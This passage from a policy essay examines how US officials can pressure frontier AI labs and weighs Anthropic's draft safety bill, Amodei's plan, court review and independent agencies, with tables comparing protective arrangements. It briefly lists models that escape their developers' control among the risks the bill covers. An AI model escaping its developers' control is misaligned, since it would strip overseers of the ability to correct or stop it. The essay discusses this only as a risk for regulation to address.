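Better rules for letters would also do nothing about informal requests. Mowshowitz recounts in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wanted to give more companies access to Mythos. The White House said no, and Anthropic complied. Mowshowitz also cites Neil Chilson's warning that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections. By October the administration had a framework for reviewing frontier models but had not published it, so labs would struggle to show that officials had departed from its criteria. Conner (2026),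 in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Other reforms would reduce officials' discretion over permits and compulsory orders. The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would make it harder for agencies to withdraw federal approvals they have already given, as the Interior Department effectively did with Empire Wind. Granting permits on fixed criteria would go further, though residents would lose some of their power to stop a harmful project. The proposed renewal of the Defense Production Act, H.R. 7688, would limit compulsory orders to declared emergencies.

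Statutory limits on surveillance and weapons would protect labs differently, by removing the disputed uses from "any lawful use" for every supplier. In 2024 the House passed one such limit, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but it did not become law. A limit like this would deprive investigators of a quick source of information. The act would also have settled the question that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated in private over a weekend.

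### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has also asked for a government power that could be used against it. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that officials need a way to stop or discourage releases that could well lead to catastrophe, but without "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposed regime, which is modelled on aviation safety, with one OpenAI had proposed eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not stop a release.

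Anthropic then produced two versions of the idea. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress, and on 30 November Amodei set out his broader plan. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) gives the fullest summary of Amodei's plan in *AI*.

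| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Release or use of a model | Release, internal use and training |
| When | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An "unacceptable risk", or abilities that pass a threshold without matching safeguards |
| Who decides | A judge | A qualified agency, through a defined process |
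| Who tests | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom labs may pay | Agencies or third parties they license, with evaluators also working inside labs |
| State laws | Overrides some | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

Anthropic's AI safety bill angered safety advocates. Hashim called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

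The bill's high bar makes more sense as protection against officials. The June order would probably have failed to meet it, because Anthropic's tests showed that eight other models could produce the same exploit. But the bar might also stop officials from acting on a serious danger that is months away. Amodei's plan corrects this by letting an agency act earlier, and it covers training as well as release. Barnett gives a good reason to cover training. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody can prove to a rival country that every copy of a finished model is gone.

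Giving an agency the power to stop unsafe training would protect careful labs from being undercut, since their rivals would face the same limit. A lab under pressure from investors or officials to move faster could also cite the agency's ruling. Neither proposal would have settled the Pentagon dispute, though. The bill covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, but not a government's use of a working model to watch its own citizens.

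### Keeping a power to block from becoming a lever

*Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (Reason, 2026) accuses Amodei of having a short memory because he proposed letting the government decide which models reach the market, even though the administration had already tried to punish Anthropic. Amodei asks for a process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions, but Reason notes that he doesn't define an unacceptable risk.

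If a lab refused a military contract while an agency was reviewing its next model, the agency could pressure the lab by prolonging the review, without mentioning the contract. In the invented example above, a 60-day delay to the lab's best models costs about $4 billion, many times the value of the contract. Parekh describes the combined powers in Amodei's plan as close to a licence to train, so officials could apply this pressure before the lab had a product to sell.

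Requiring a technical finding would make such pressure harder to disguise. The agency would have to say which test a model failed, show the lab the evidence, and apply the same test to comparable models from rivals. It could publish most of this and give classified details to a judge. But testing can't yet settle many questions about how a model will behave, so officials would still need to use judgement where the evidence is unclear.

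A court can check that judgement if it acts quickly. Judge Lin took 17 days to give Anthropic interim relief, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide against it. The law could let an agency impose a short emergency pause on its own but require a judge's approval to extend it. Federal courts already issue temporary restraining orders that usually last up to 14 days. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security, though, so a right to a hearing would protect a lab much better if the government had to prove its case.

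An independent agency would separate the people who judge models from the people who buy them. Its members could serve fixed terms, and the law could forbid them from considering a lab's contracts, politics or public statements. Independence from the president is hard to guarantee. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals take effect while the cases continued. The agency would also need enough skilled staff, or it would unintentionally delay models. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what such regimes need to work doesn't exist yet.

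A deadline with automatic approval would limit those delays, but it could also let a dangerous model through before testing is finished. That risk may be acceptable for ordinary releases, but probably not for models near a dangerous threshold. A lab that wants strong safety regulation has to accept that officials will sometimes mistakenly hold up its models for weeks.

Any of these arrangements would need votes that Congress lacked in 2026. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could push an AI bill through despite a chilly response from the White House. Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto. He has little reason to sign limits on his own officials' powers, so new powers over labs may well become law before the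 safeguards do.

### Arrangements and levers compared

The ratings below are judgements, and several rest on a single case. A dash means little or no protection.

| Arrangement | Contracts | Supply chain designation | Export order | Permits | Suppliers and investors | Compulsory order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few public contracts | Strong | Some | – | – | – | – |
| Several cloud and chip suppliers | – | – | – | – | Some | – |
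| Sites under several authorities | – | – | – | Strong | – | – |
| Large cash reserve | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Trust and founder control | – | – | – | – | Strong | – |
| Joint commitments among labs | Strong, if lawful | Some | – | – | – | – |
| State and EU safety duties | – | – | – | – | Some | Some |
| Narrower supply chain law | – | Strong | – | – | – | – |
| Published export rules and quick review | – | – | Strong | – | – | – |
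| Permits on fixed criteria | – | – | – | Strong | – | – |
| Legal limits on surveillance and weapons | Strong | Some | – | – | – | Strong |
| Power to block unsafe models, with safeguards | – | – | Some, but adds a new lever | – | Some | – |

Cash, spare suppliers and founder control protect whatever a lab's leaders want to do. A lab could use them to resist the Pentagon, but also to keep a dangerous model on sale or to drop its safety policy when a rival got ahead. Google and OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to remove their limits on military work. Legal duties are more useful for protecting safety commitments because they restrict the lab as well as the officials who make demands of it.

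Outside evaluators could also help by showing whether a lab keeps its promises, if they can publish their findings. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up. Reason points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company may have had good reasons, since the details could have helped its rivals, but readers had to trust METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence.
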